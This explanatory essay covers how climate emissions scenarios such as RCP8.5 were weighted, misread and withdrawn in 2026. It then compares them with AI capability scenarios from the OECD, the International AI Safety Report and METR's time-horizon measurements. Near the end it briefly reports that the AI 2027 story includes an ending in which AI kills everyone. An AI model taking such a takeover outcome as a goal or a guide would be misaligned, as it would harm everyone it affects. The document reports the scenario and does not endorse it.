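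The 35% figure assumes no new climate policy, whereas the later study's figure of under 1% is based on emissions paths from experts who took possible policy changes into account. Some of the difference therefore comes from P(policy), the factor the SRES authors had been unwilling to estimate.

*Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* is a useful check because it leaves out new mitigation policies. The study fitted a simple economic model to more than a century of data and to expert assessments, and its results for 2030 agreed with the IEA-based view. It did not include land-use emissions, so it can't settle that part of the dispute. It also described future emissions as deeply uncertain, with no consensus on their probability distribution.

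The climate of RCP8.5 is still relevant even if the chance of reaching 8.5 watts by 2100 is low. Hausfather told Scientific American that temperatures would keep rising after 2100, so a milder path could reach the same warming later. The ten-million-member study put the chance of exceeding 8.5 watts by 2150 at about 7%. Researchers rarely run climate models beyond 2100, and Bob Kopp of Rutgers University has said that RCP8.5 is useful for seeing how the models simulate a world 5°C warmer.

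### What the IPCC said in its sixth assessment

In August 2021, the IPCC wrote in the first chapter of its report on physical science that the likelihood of scenarios with very high emissions, including RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, "is considered low" because of "recent developments in the energy sector". It cited both Hausfather and Peters' commentary and their reply to Schwalm. It added that stronger feedbacks could produce the concentrations in these scenarios from lower emissions.

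*Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, a 2022 chapter from the working group on limiting emissions, described high-end scenarios as "considerably less likely since AR5", the fifth assessment, but said they "cannot be ruled out". It also stated with high confidence that the highest scenarios in the literature, with more than 5°C of warming by 2100, assumed rapid economic growth and pervasive failures of climate policy.

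SRES had declined to call any scenario more or less likely than another. In 2021 the panel departed from this and called the likelihood of two scenarios low, based on evidence about energy. It did so despite the objection that nobody can judge how likely human choices are.

The change was limited. The same section of the 2021 report began with the old rule: "In general, no likelihood is attached to the scenarios assessed in this Report." The panel gave no likelihood for the middle or bottom of the range, and it kept SSP5-8.5 among the five scenarios it used most.

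"Low" was also vague by the IPCC's own standards. In the same report, "unlikely" meant a chance of 0 to 33%, "very unlikely" 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1%, but "low" had no number. The report's definition of a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome included outcomes whose probability is "not well known". A planner could not learn from the assessment whether the chance was nearer 20% or 0.5%.

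## How the highest scenario was withdrawn in 2026 and how that was read

In 2021 the IPCC called the likelihood of SSP5-8.5 low but kept using the scenario. The researchers who design scenarios for the next assessment have now dropped it. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out its replacements in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and wrote that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". Much of the argument that followed was about the words "have become", which imply that such emissions were once plausible.

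### Seven scenarios and no no-policy baseline

The new set began at a workshop in Reading, England, in June 2023. *Pathways to next generation scenarios for CMIP7* (van Vuuren, Tebaldi and O'Neill, 2023) reports that participants wanted a middle scenario that continued current policies and a high one below SSP5-8.5, possibly near 7 watts per square metre. They also wanted plain-language names, because labels such as SSP2-4.5 had led people to think that each forcing level belonged to one storyline.

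The final emissions data came out on 1 September 2026. Hausfather, writing for Carbon Brief, ran them through 841 versions of a simple climate model to reflect uncertainty about how the climate responds. Negative emissions mean that people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they add.

| Scenario | What happens | Net CO2 in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming in 2100 (°C, with 5–95% range) |
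|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 55 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | The policies of 2025 continue unchanged | 34 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | As "high" until mid-century, then deep cuts | −1 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-low | As "medium" until 2040, then cuts | −9 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | −9 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Warming passes 1.5°C by more, then large removals bring it down | −25 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
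| Very low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | −6 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

"Medium" includes only policies that governments are carrying out. It leaves out their pledges under the Paris Agreement and any net-zero targets without policies behind them, so emissions in 2030 are higher than governments have promised. "High" assumes that governments roll back policy, interest in fossil fuels revives, and clean technology progresses slowly, in a world of rival regions much like that of A2.

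None of the seven scenarios assumes a world without climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that "high" is neither a business-as-usual scenario nor a reference for the others, to discourage readers from treating it as they treated RCP8.5. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, expects some users to ignore this warning. Dropping the no-policy baseline also leaves nothing in the set against which to measure what existing policies have achieved.

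### How far the top came down

Van Vuuren and colleagues count a scenario as plausible if its likelihood is "non-negligible". They say the old high emissions no longer qualify because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions. *New global emission scenarios*, from van Vuuren's own university, Utrecht, adds that emissions have largely followed a middle course in recent years, which by itself lowers any projection that starts from today. Recent emissions also moved the bottom of the range. They did not fall after 2020, so the designers no longer consider it plausible to stay below 1.5°C throughout the century.

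In SSP5-8.5, the world emits about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, compared with 55 billion in the new "high" scenario. Total emissions from 2024 to 2100 fall by half, from about 7,600 to 3,820 billion tonnes. Warming in 2100 falls proportionally less, from 4.7 to 3.3°C in Hausfather's comparison, because the world had already warmed by more than 1°C before 2024. The highest scenarios of the three previous generations, A1FI, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, all produce between 4.6 and 4.9°C in the same climate model, so this is the first time warming in the highest scenario has fallen. "High" also produces less warming than SSP3-7.0, the old average scenario without climate policy, which reaches 3.7°C.

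News reports in the spring gave different figures because the April paper used placeholder emissions to illustrate the design while the modelling teams finished their work. The teams' own data were under embargo until September. Pielke (2026) used the placeholders in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, which gave fossil-fuel and industrial emissions in "high" as 71 billion tonnes in 2100. Eos and Utrecht University both reported warming of about 3.5°C. Pielke later calculated that cumulative carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was 21% lower in the final version of "high" than in the placeholder, and 18% lower in "medium". Estimates of warming changed less, partly because they also depend on other gases, land use and the settings of the climate model.

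The September temperatures are provisional too. The full climate models are only now running the scenarios, and for the first time most of the models will start from carbon dioxide emissions and calculate how much stays in the air. This addresses Mann's objection about feedbacks and will probably widen each scenario's range of warming.

The designers' judgement that "high" is plausible depends on assumptions about climate damage and fossil fuel supply. All seven scenarios leave out any damage from climate change to economies or harvests, because other researchers will use the results to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. This omission matters most in the hottest scenario. In "high", the world also burns considerably more fossil fuel than known reserves contain, though less than the estimated total underground, so part of the old dispute about coal still applies.

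### Likelihood, and what readers will make of "medium"

The new set still has no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have produced probabilistic emissions projections, but say these depend on subjective judgements that the field does not widely share. SRES gave much the same reason a quarter-century earlier.

The designers go a little further than SRES. They asked for a "high" scenario that was as high as plausible and a "very low" scenario that was as low as plausible, and they expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between. They leave it to later research to determine how much less likely.

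They also write that "medium" should not be considered a "most likely" scenario. Readers will probably treat it as one anyway. Analysts singled out IS92a from the 1992 set even though nothing in its name marked it as the middle scenario. The new scenario is called "medium" and is tied to current policy, which makes it an obvious choice for readers who want a single future and have learned that the extremes are less likely.

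Experts have already moved in that direction. In July, Pielke quoted the designers' warning and, in the same post, proposed treating the range from "medium-to-low" to "medium" as the equivalent of a baseline. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, Gavin Schmidt (2026) says that banks and consultants used the previous generation's projections as if they were real predictions, and that people planning adaptation often assumed a particular pathway was the most likely.

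Treating "medium" as a forecast would still be a mistake, though a much smaller one than treating RCP8.5 as a forecast. "Medium" is the second warmest of the seven scenarios, and the middle one by warming is "medium-to-low", at 2.3°C. "Medium" also assumes that climate policy will not change for 75 years, which hardly anyone expects. Hausfather thinks governments will probably keep strengthening their policies, as they have for two decades, though he notes that they may also weaken them, as the United States has under Trump. If policies do strengthen overall, the 2.9°C in "medium" is too high for a central estimate. Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors national policies, puts warming under existing policies at 2.6°C.

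The 2.2 to 3.9°C range around "medium" could also mislead people. It describes how the climate might respond to one emissions path and includes no uncertainty about what governments will do, but a reader could easily take it for the range of everything that might happen.

### Trump's post and Schmidt's reply

Pielke announced the change in his newsletter on 29 April and called it the most significant development in climate research in decades. Most of the English-language press ignored it. On 16 May President Trump wrote on social media that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Pielke recounts in *Not the Droids You are Looking For* that within 48 hours the New York Times, the Washington Post, Bloomberg and the Associated Press had all covered the scenarios. Many people therefore first heard of the withdrawal as a story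 about whether climate science had been wrong.

McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, corrected the post on two points. The IPCC had not admitted anything, because it neither produces nor owns these scenarios, and RCP8.5 was never a forecast. A group under the World Climate Research Programme produced the new set, and van Vuuren told McSweeney et al. that the IPCC's comments on the drafts carried no more weight than any other reviewer's. The IPCC did organize SRES, so the accusation would have been aimed at the right body in 2000.

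His administration had made a better argument in an executive order of May 2025. It objected that federal agencies had relied on RCP8.5, and noted scientists' warnings that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". Hausfather and Peters had said the same in *Nature*. The 2026 post turned this complaint about how people used the scenario into a claim that the science behind it had failed.

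Pielke exaggerated too when he wrote that the old high scenarios "describe impossible futures". The designers define an implausible scenario as one with a negligible likelihood, which is different from an impossible one. He also lists SSP3-7.0 among the scenarios they had declared implausible. The paper's statement about implausibility names only SSP5-8.5, but his inference is fair, since the new "high" scenario is meant to have the highest plausible emissions, and these are lower than in SSP3-7.0.

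Schmidt replied on 20 May that nothing unusual had happened. Every round of climate modelling gets new scenarios, because each set has to join up with observed emissions, and the year where they join has moved from 2000 to 2005, 2014 and now 2023. He called it bad faith to present a scheduled update as an admission. A new set was due, as he said, but the change was more than routine, because no earlier update had lowered the top of the range and this time the designers said outright that the emissions in the old highest scenario were implausible.

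Schmidt's defence of very high scenarios is stronger. For its 2021 report, the IPCC described the climate at fixed levels of warming by averaging models at the point when they reached each level. Only the SSP5-8.5 runs had enough models that reached 3 and 4°C. He also describes a comparison of ice-sheet models in which none melted Greenland's ice as fast as it was actually melting, even with the RCP8.5 climate. He argues that an exaggerated forcing may give a more realistic result when a model responds too weakly.

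Pielke answered in the comments that he had long accepted such uses of extreme scenarios. So the two men disagree more about how much damage the misuse of RCP8.5 did than about what it is good for. Nobody has measured that damage. In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, the energy analyst Michael Liebreich counted 105,000 papers in Google Scholar that mention RCP8.5. He suggested that perhaps the majority use it inappropriately, but a count of mentions can't support that guess.

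### How much of the change was progress

Some official and academic readers took the withdrawal as good news about climate action. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to "real progress", and a University of Melbourne article is titled *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario – because action is making a difference*. Chris Smith, one of the designers, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 had not been implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future".

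Pielke, in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, rejects this account. He compares it to the reasoning of a father who sees his son grow a foot between the ages of 12 and 16, calculates that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28, and later credits a good diet when he stops at 6 feet 2. For Pielke, a scenario's plausibility depends on the theory and evidence available when its authors write it. He argues that RCP8.5 failed that test from the start because it relied on coal and assumed that the cost of solar panels, which had been falling for about fifty years, would fall more slowly. He therefore sees cheap solar power as the continuation of a trend the scenario should have included, not as a surprise that made it obsolete.

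This argument is good for solar power but less decisive for coal. Global coal use had risen by nearly 50% in the decade before 2011, and few people knew then that the growth was about to slow. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, take a position between Smith's and Pielke's. They concede that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may not have been particularly plausible even in 2011, but think that a doubling was possible. They then try to estimate how much of the difference between RCP8.5 and the world's present course is due to progress.

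Using the placeholder data, they put warming in 2100 at 2.8°C for "medium", about 1.7°C less than for RCP8.5. To credit all of that to progress, one would have to believe that the world had been heading for RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues instead start from the average of the baseline scenarios in the database for the IPCC's 2022 report, which is about 3.5°C. The calculation is then simple:

- from RCP8.5 to the average baseline: 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.0°C, which reflects an unlikely starting point
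- from the average baseline to current policies: 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C, which reflects progress

About 40% of the apparent 1.7°C improvement from the old highest scenario to current policies is real. This estimate does not apply to the 1.4°C gap between the old highest scenario and the new one.

The sizes of both parts depend on the 3.5°C starting point. Each tenth of a degree added to it moves a tenth of a degree from the first part to the second. A world that had been heading for 4°C would have made 1.2°C of progress, and one heading for 3°C only 0.2°C. Hausfather and colleagues say that nobody can know the true figure. Averaging a database also has the same weakness as giving the SRES scenarios equal weights.

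The 3.5°C figure may be too low or too high. Some of the baselines date from after 2011 and already include part of the fall in clean energy costs, which would make the estimate of progress too small. But if Pielke is right that all these scenarios share a mistaken theory about a return to coal, their average is too high and so is the estimate of progress. Independent figures from the time give some support to Hausfather and colleagues. Before the Paris Agreement, the IEA expected about 3.5°C and Climate Action Tracker 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate has since fallen by 1.0°C, somewhat more than 0.7°C.

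"Progress" here also includes more than climate policy, because some of the 0.7°C comes from cheaper technology that might have arrived anyway. Hausfather and colleagues reply that much of the technology came from government decisions, such as American research funding in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s, and later Chinese investment. This makes policy and technology hard to separate, and they do not try. The European Commission's reading is therefore partly right, but more than half of the fall from RCP8.5 corrects a starting point that was never likely.

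### The opposite complaint, that researchers neglect high warming

Some critics objected that researchers used RCP8.5 far too much, but others argued that research paid too little attention to very high warming. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues wrote that the possibility that climate change could lead to societal collapse, or even human extinction, was dangerously underexplored, and called for research on how it might happen.

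Florian Jehn and colleagues had supplied some evidence in *Betting on the best case* (2021). They used software to count how often the IPCC's reports mentioned different levels of warming, and compared the counts with how likely each level was. Warming of 3°C or more received less attention than its probability justified. A second study in 2022 found that the focus of the assessment reports had moved towards lower temperatures. This shift happened partly because governments adopted targets of 1.5 and 2°C and wanted to know about them, so the counts do not show that scientists were avoiding the subject of high warming.

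Both complaints can be true, because a study can use an extreme scenario without examining extreme warming or its combined effects. A paper that uses RCP8.5 to project rainfall in 2050 describes a world that has warmed by less than 3°C. Even a study that runs to 2100 usually follows one consequence, such as the yield of a crop. Kemp and colleagues were concerned with what happens when harvests fail, people migrate and states come into conflict at the same time, and thousands of separate RCP8.5 papers do not answer that question.

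Researchers who treated RCP8.5 as the expected future also had less reason to ask about its worst consequences. They would tend to estimate the average damage at 4.5°C, while someone who saw that temperature as an unlikely disaster would be more likely to ask what would fail. The literature could therefore include many studies that used RCP8.5 but very little about catastrophe.

The withdrawal also does not rule out high warming, because emissions lower than RCP8.5's could still cause it. On Hausfather's figures, the "medium" scenario has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150 if emissions continue. The "high" scenario has about a 60% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 and about a 20% chance of reaching 5°C.

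The withdrawal could make the neglect worse by leaving researchers with fewer simulations of a world 4°C warmer. They have relied on SSP5-8.5 for these. Under the new "high" scenario, the median model run reaches only 3.3°C by 2100, so relatively few models will get to 4°C by then. The designers have asked modelling groups to continue every scenario to at least 2150, by which time more models should reach 4°C. But the socio-economic projections behind the scenarios stop in 2100, so the people and economies of 2150 are harder to describe than those of 2100.

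## How international assessments build ranges of future AI capability

International assessments of AI have recently begun to publish ranges like the one the IPCC published in 2000. Two publications from February 2026 use the same four scenarios for 2030 and give them no probabilities. The scenarios range from AI progress stalling to AI systems matching or surpassing people at most mental work.

The scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The paper does not represent the OECD's official view. The second publication, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is an assessment that governments requested at a 2023 summit in Britain. It reached a much wider audience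 than the working paper.

### Four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed published research, interviewed nine experts, extrapolated past trends, and had a larger OECD expert group review the results. They used evidence available up to October 2025. The four scenarios are:

- **Progress stalls.** AI systems in 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they make things up, lose track of long tasks and need a lot of human help.
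- **Progress slows.** AI systems are useful assistants that can complete clearly defined tasks lasting hours or days. They are still poor at learning new skills after their developers release them.
- **Progress continues.** AI systems can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person about a month, with only general direction.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI systems match or surpass people in most or all cognitive abilities and can pursue broad goals on their own. Robots still mostly lag behind people.

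Each scenario has a storyline about how it could happen, and a historical analogue. Passenger aircraft, for example, got much faster between 1930 and 1960, and then their speeds levelled off at about 500 knots. Each scenario also has scores on nine OECD indicators of ability, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The scores don't change if progress stalls. If it accelerates, seven of them rise to 5 and the two for physical abilities rise to 4.

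Much of the difference between the scenarios depends on whether larger training runs keep producing better systems. The computing power used to train the most advanced models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that this growth could continue until about 2030, when electricity supply would start to limit it. But more computing power might bring smaller gains than before, and investors might then stop paying for it.

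Another uncertainty is how far newer training methods will generalise. Developers now reward models for reasoning to answers that a computer can check, a method that works best in mathematics and programming. Progress could continue or accelerate if the resulting skills carry over to other work, and could slow if they don't.

AI systems might also speed up AI research, but the evidence is mixed. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In another trial, experienced programmers were about 20% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

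The storylines also include political and economic choices. Progress could stall because models stop improving, because investment collapses, or because of government policy. The SRES scenarios all excluded climate policy, but the OECD scenarios share no assumption of this kind. Any probability for "stalls" would therefore have to combine the chance of a technical limit with the chance that governments or investors hold development back.

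The four scenarios do not cover every possibility either. They assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, so the assessment adds eight variants, including one in which AI systems have poor memories and one in which they far surpass people. It also mentions that progress could be fast until 2027 and then stop. *AI Scenarios 2030*, written for British policymakers, similarly groups five futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or accelerated.

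### An informal weighting

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain to forecast accurately. This is a simpler reason than the SRES gave, since it does not depend on the idea that human choices can't have probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible, meaning that there isn't enough evidence to rule any of them out. They give no probability threshold, so a plausible scenario could have a 2% or a 50% chance.

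They do, however, report the levels of performance that the experts expected for 2030, which matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. All the experts thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, and some included "accelerates" or a complete stall in that range.

This remark amounts to an informal weighting. The OECD set, like the four RCPs, has no single middle scenario, but the experts expected one of the middle two rather than either extreme. Readers who need weights will probably start from this remark.

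The weighting is too vague to use in a calculation. According to the published list of questions, the interviewers asked the experts what level of performance they expected, but not for probabilities. An expert who gave the two middle scenarios a combined chance of 95% could have answered the same way as one who gave them 55%. The difference matters to a government preparing for "accelerates", because the first expert leaves at most 5% for that scenario and the second could leave 40%.

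Nine people are also a small sample, and the authors chose them for their technical knowledge rather than to represent the field. Among the arguments against a stall, the authors include their own judgement, based on past trends, that some new algorithms are likely to improve AI between 2025 and 2030.

### What a time horizon measures

Hobbs and colleagues make the scenarios more concrete by estimating the length of the tasks that AI systems will be able to complete in 2030. They use the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). Most of the data come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

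METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly as tasks get longer, to the system's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is:

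P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 ÷ 2, so h is the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take roughly two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

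METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a computer can usually score the result. The people METR times know little about the project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the code well. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

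Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tests, often with less reliable data. From these results, Hobbs and colleagues took a horizon of 741 minutes for scientific questions and 1.8 minutes for using a computer by sight. The horizon for scientific questions had been doubling every 2.5 months. The horizon for self-driving cars, measured as how long the car drives without human intervention, took 20 months to double.

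### The arithmetic for software

The OECD projections for software start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. (The text of the annex gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, probably a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes, but the accompanying table has 137.) Each scenario then applies a different rule:

- If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once and stops.
- If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
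- If it continues, every doubling takes seven months.
- If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Eight doublings at seven months each take 56 months, roughly from October 2025 to June 2030. Under "continues", the horizon therefore grows to 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or 24.4 days of 24 hours, and the paper gives 24 days.

For "slows", the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, or about 43 months altogether. The fifth would take another 20 months, so it is not complete by mid-2030. For n doublings, the total time in months is:

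7 × (1.3^n − 1) ÷ 0.3

Setting this equal to 56 gives about 4.7 doublings. For "accelerates", the formula is 7 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1, and setting it equal to 56 gives about 15.3 doublings.

| Scenario | Doublings in 56 months | Calculated horizon | Figure in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | 4.7 | 58 hours (2.4 days) | 2 days |
| Continues | 8 | 585 hours (24.4 days) | 24 days |
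| Accelerates | 15.3 | About 90,000 hours | More than 1 month |

The published figures for software therefore follow from the stated rules, if they were rounded down. Applying the same 56 months to the other kinds of work does not reproduce every figure, presumably because those measurements began on different dates.

The units are easy to misread because METR measures time spent working, but the paper converts minutes into days of 24 hours. A task of 585 hours would take someone who works eight hours a day 73 working days, or about three and a half months. "Slows" gives a horizon of about seven working days instead of two. The paper stops its projections at one month because its authors think the measure stops being useful for longer tasks, but their month is 43,830 minutes, or more than four months of full-time work. With an ordinary working month of about 168 hours, the "continues" line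 would pass one month in spring 2029.

The projected horizon also depends on the success rate required. At a constant seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes would grow to 111 hours, or about 14 working days. The same trend gives a horizon of three and a half months at a 50% success rate.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in the accelerating scenario "relatively arbitrary", but it largely explains why that scenario arrives by 2030. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, even an endless series of doublings takes only 70 months (7 ÷ 0.1), and the line becomes infinitely steep in the summer of 2031. If each doubling is 30% faster than the last, the total falls to 23 months. They calculate that the scenario would then arrive in 2027, whereas doublings 3% faster would delay it to 2034. With no acceleration, it would arrive in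 2037.

The choice of a seven-month doubling time matters as much, though it has received less attention. That figure describes the whole period since 2019, but by July 2025, before the OECD's cut-off for evidence, METR had reported that the horizon might have doubled every four months in 2024. At that rate, the software horizon would double 14 times in 56 months and reach about 37,000 hours. This is far beyond the one-month limit and much closer to the OECD's "accelerates" than to its "continues".

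"Progress continues" can therefore mean two very different futures, depending on which part of the past continues. The label sounds like a neutral reference case, much as "business as usual" did for emissions. The OECD describes the whole set of scenarios as "a baseline for analysing future developments", but using "Progress continues" alone as the baseline means choosing the slower of two measured trends.

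### What newer systems did to the range

The OECD published the paper on 3 February 2026, four months after its cut-off for evidence. A few days earlier, METR (2026) had released new estimates based on a larger set of tasks, which put the software horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. The OECD's stalling scenario gives a horizon of 274 minutes for 2030, so a system had already passed it when the paper came out.

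Part of this difference comes from the new set of tasks, which also raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, to about 214 minutes. On the new scale, a plateau at twice GPT-5's horizon would be about seven hours, which Opus 4.5 had not reached. But METR put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Anthropic released it in the same month as the OECD paper. Even after adjusting for the new tasks, a model had exceeded the plateau no more than a few weeks after publication.

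Opus 4.6 was also ahead of the other three scenarios. Four months after the starting date, both "continues" and "accelerates" give a horizon of about 3.4 hours. If the starting point rises to 214 minutes, neither reaches 12 hours until autumn 2026. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 in six months, which means it doubled roughly every three and a half months. METR's new estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was even shorter, at 89 days, down from 109 on the old tasks. (The January figures predate a correction in March that lowered some recent estimates.)

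These measurements rule out the OECD scenario's claim that software horizons would stop at about four hours, but they don't rule out a later stall. Progress could stop in 2027, for example, with a horizon of several days. The other parts of the scenario need separate evidence, because a system can complete longer programming tasks and still be unreliable, learn little from experience, or be unable to control a robot.

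A new edition could fix this by starting the plateau from the latest measurement. Climate modellers similarly join each new set of scenarios to recent emissions. AI scenarios need updating more often, because the OECD's starting point was out of date within months, whereas global emissions rarely change by more than a few per cent in a year.

It may soon be hard to tell which trend AI is following. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. It could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, because measurements above that are unreliable with its current tasks. The three scenarios in which progress does not stall all pass this limit well before 2030, so METR would need longer tasks to tell them apart. Such tasks are expensive to create because skilled people have to spend days on each one to show how long it takes.

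### The range in the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers worked with the OECD on the scenarios and reproduced all four in a chapter on capabilities by 2030.

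The two publications are not fully independent. Of the nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, six were senior advisers to the Safety Report and a seventh was Bengio. The Safety Report's adoption of the scenarios gave them more authority and many more readers, but it was not an independent check on whether the range was right.

The Safety Report calls the possible trajectories "plausible", as the OECD paper does, and says there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. Its summary of the scenarios leaves out the remark that the interviewed experts expected something like "slows" or "continues", the two middle scenarios, so people who read only the Safety Report would not learn this. The remark is compatible with there being little consensus, since experts may agree that the middle of the range is more likely and still disagree about which of the two scenarios to expect.

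The summary also omits the OECD's projected task lengths for each scenario. The report instead gives its own forecast that, if the trend of the past six years continues, AI systems will complete software projects lasting hours by 2027–2028 and days by 2030. The tasks in the "continues" scenario, which appears a few pages later, are a month long, partly because the OECD's projection uses a 50% success rate and the report's forecast uses 80%.

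Bengio and colleagues are more willing to state likelihoods for the inputs to AI. They write that energy shortages will "likely not" prevent further growth in computing power before 2030, and that chip shortages are unlikely to do so if investment continues. The IPCC made a similar division when it gave likelihoods for the climate's response but not for emissions.

The chapter gives one estimate that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and elsewhere another that it could grow about 3,000-fold. At the stated rate of five times a year, the first figure corresponds to three years of growth (5³ = 125) and the second to five (5⁵ = 3,125). A reader who relies on only one of these inputs could be off by a factor of about 25.

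The chapter does include a few probabilities from other researchers. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

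These figures are relevant to the "accelerates" scenario, but they are not its probability. They concern a tripling in the speed of progress, whereas the scenario requires AI systems to reach human level in most cognitive abilities by 2030. AI systems could fall short of that level even if progress tripled in speed for two years, or they could reach it with a smaller increase in speed.

In his foreword to the second edition of the Safety Report, Bengio says that it uses new work from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters, to present "more specific scenarios and forecasts". The first edition, published in January 2025, had outlined trajectories of rapid progress, and the second finds that events since then have largely been consistent with them. This is some evidence about which part of the earlier range was right, but the second edition does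 not use it to give some parts of the new range more weight than others.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) came out on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists "AI science, advances and trajectories" among the report's seven subjects.

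News coverage shows that the panel has a clear view of the near future. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can do has been doubling every few months. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel also expects AI agents to "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

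"Will soon" is a stronger claim than "plausible". If the claim is right, software capability will not stop at the OECD's four-hour plateau, and tasks of several weeks would exceed the roughly seven working days that the "slows" scenario gives for 2030. The sentence therefore supports the upper half of the OECD range, at least for software. But it gives no date or success rate, so nobody could later check it as they could a forecast that included both. The panel could be more precise in its first comprehensive report, which the UN (2026) expects in 2027.

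## How AI capability scenarios are taken as forecasts or dismissed

Many readers treated RCP8.5 as the expected future, and some later took its withdrawal as proof that the science behind it had failed. Readers of AI scenarios have made similar mistakes, although the evidence comes mostly from news coverage and shows little about what governments have planned for. The clearest case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which AI systems overtake people within about three years.

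### What the authors of *AI 2027* claimed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario AI 2027, which appeared in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming in early 2027 and then speed up AI research. They pass human level in the middle of that year, and by early 2028 they are superintelligent, meaning better than the best people at everything. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s.

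The modellers behind RCP8.5 did not offer it as a forecast, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors called *AI 2027* a "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". Readers can therefore reasonably call it a forecast, but they would be mistaken to think that Kokotajlo and his co-authors were confident in it.

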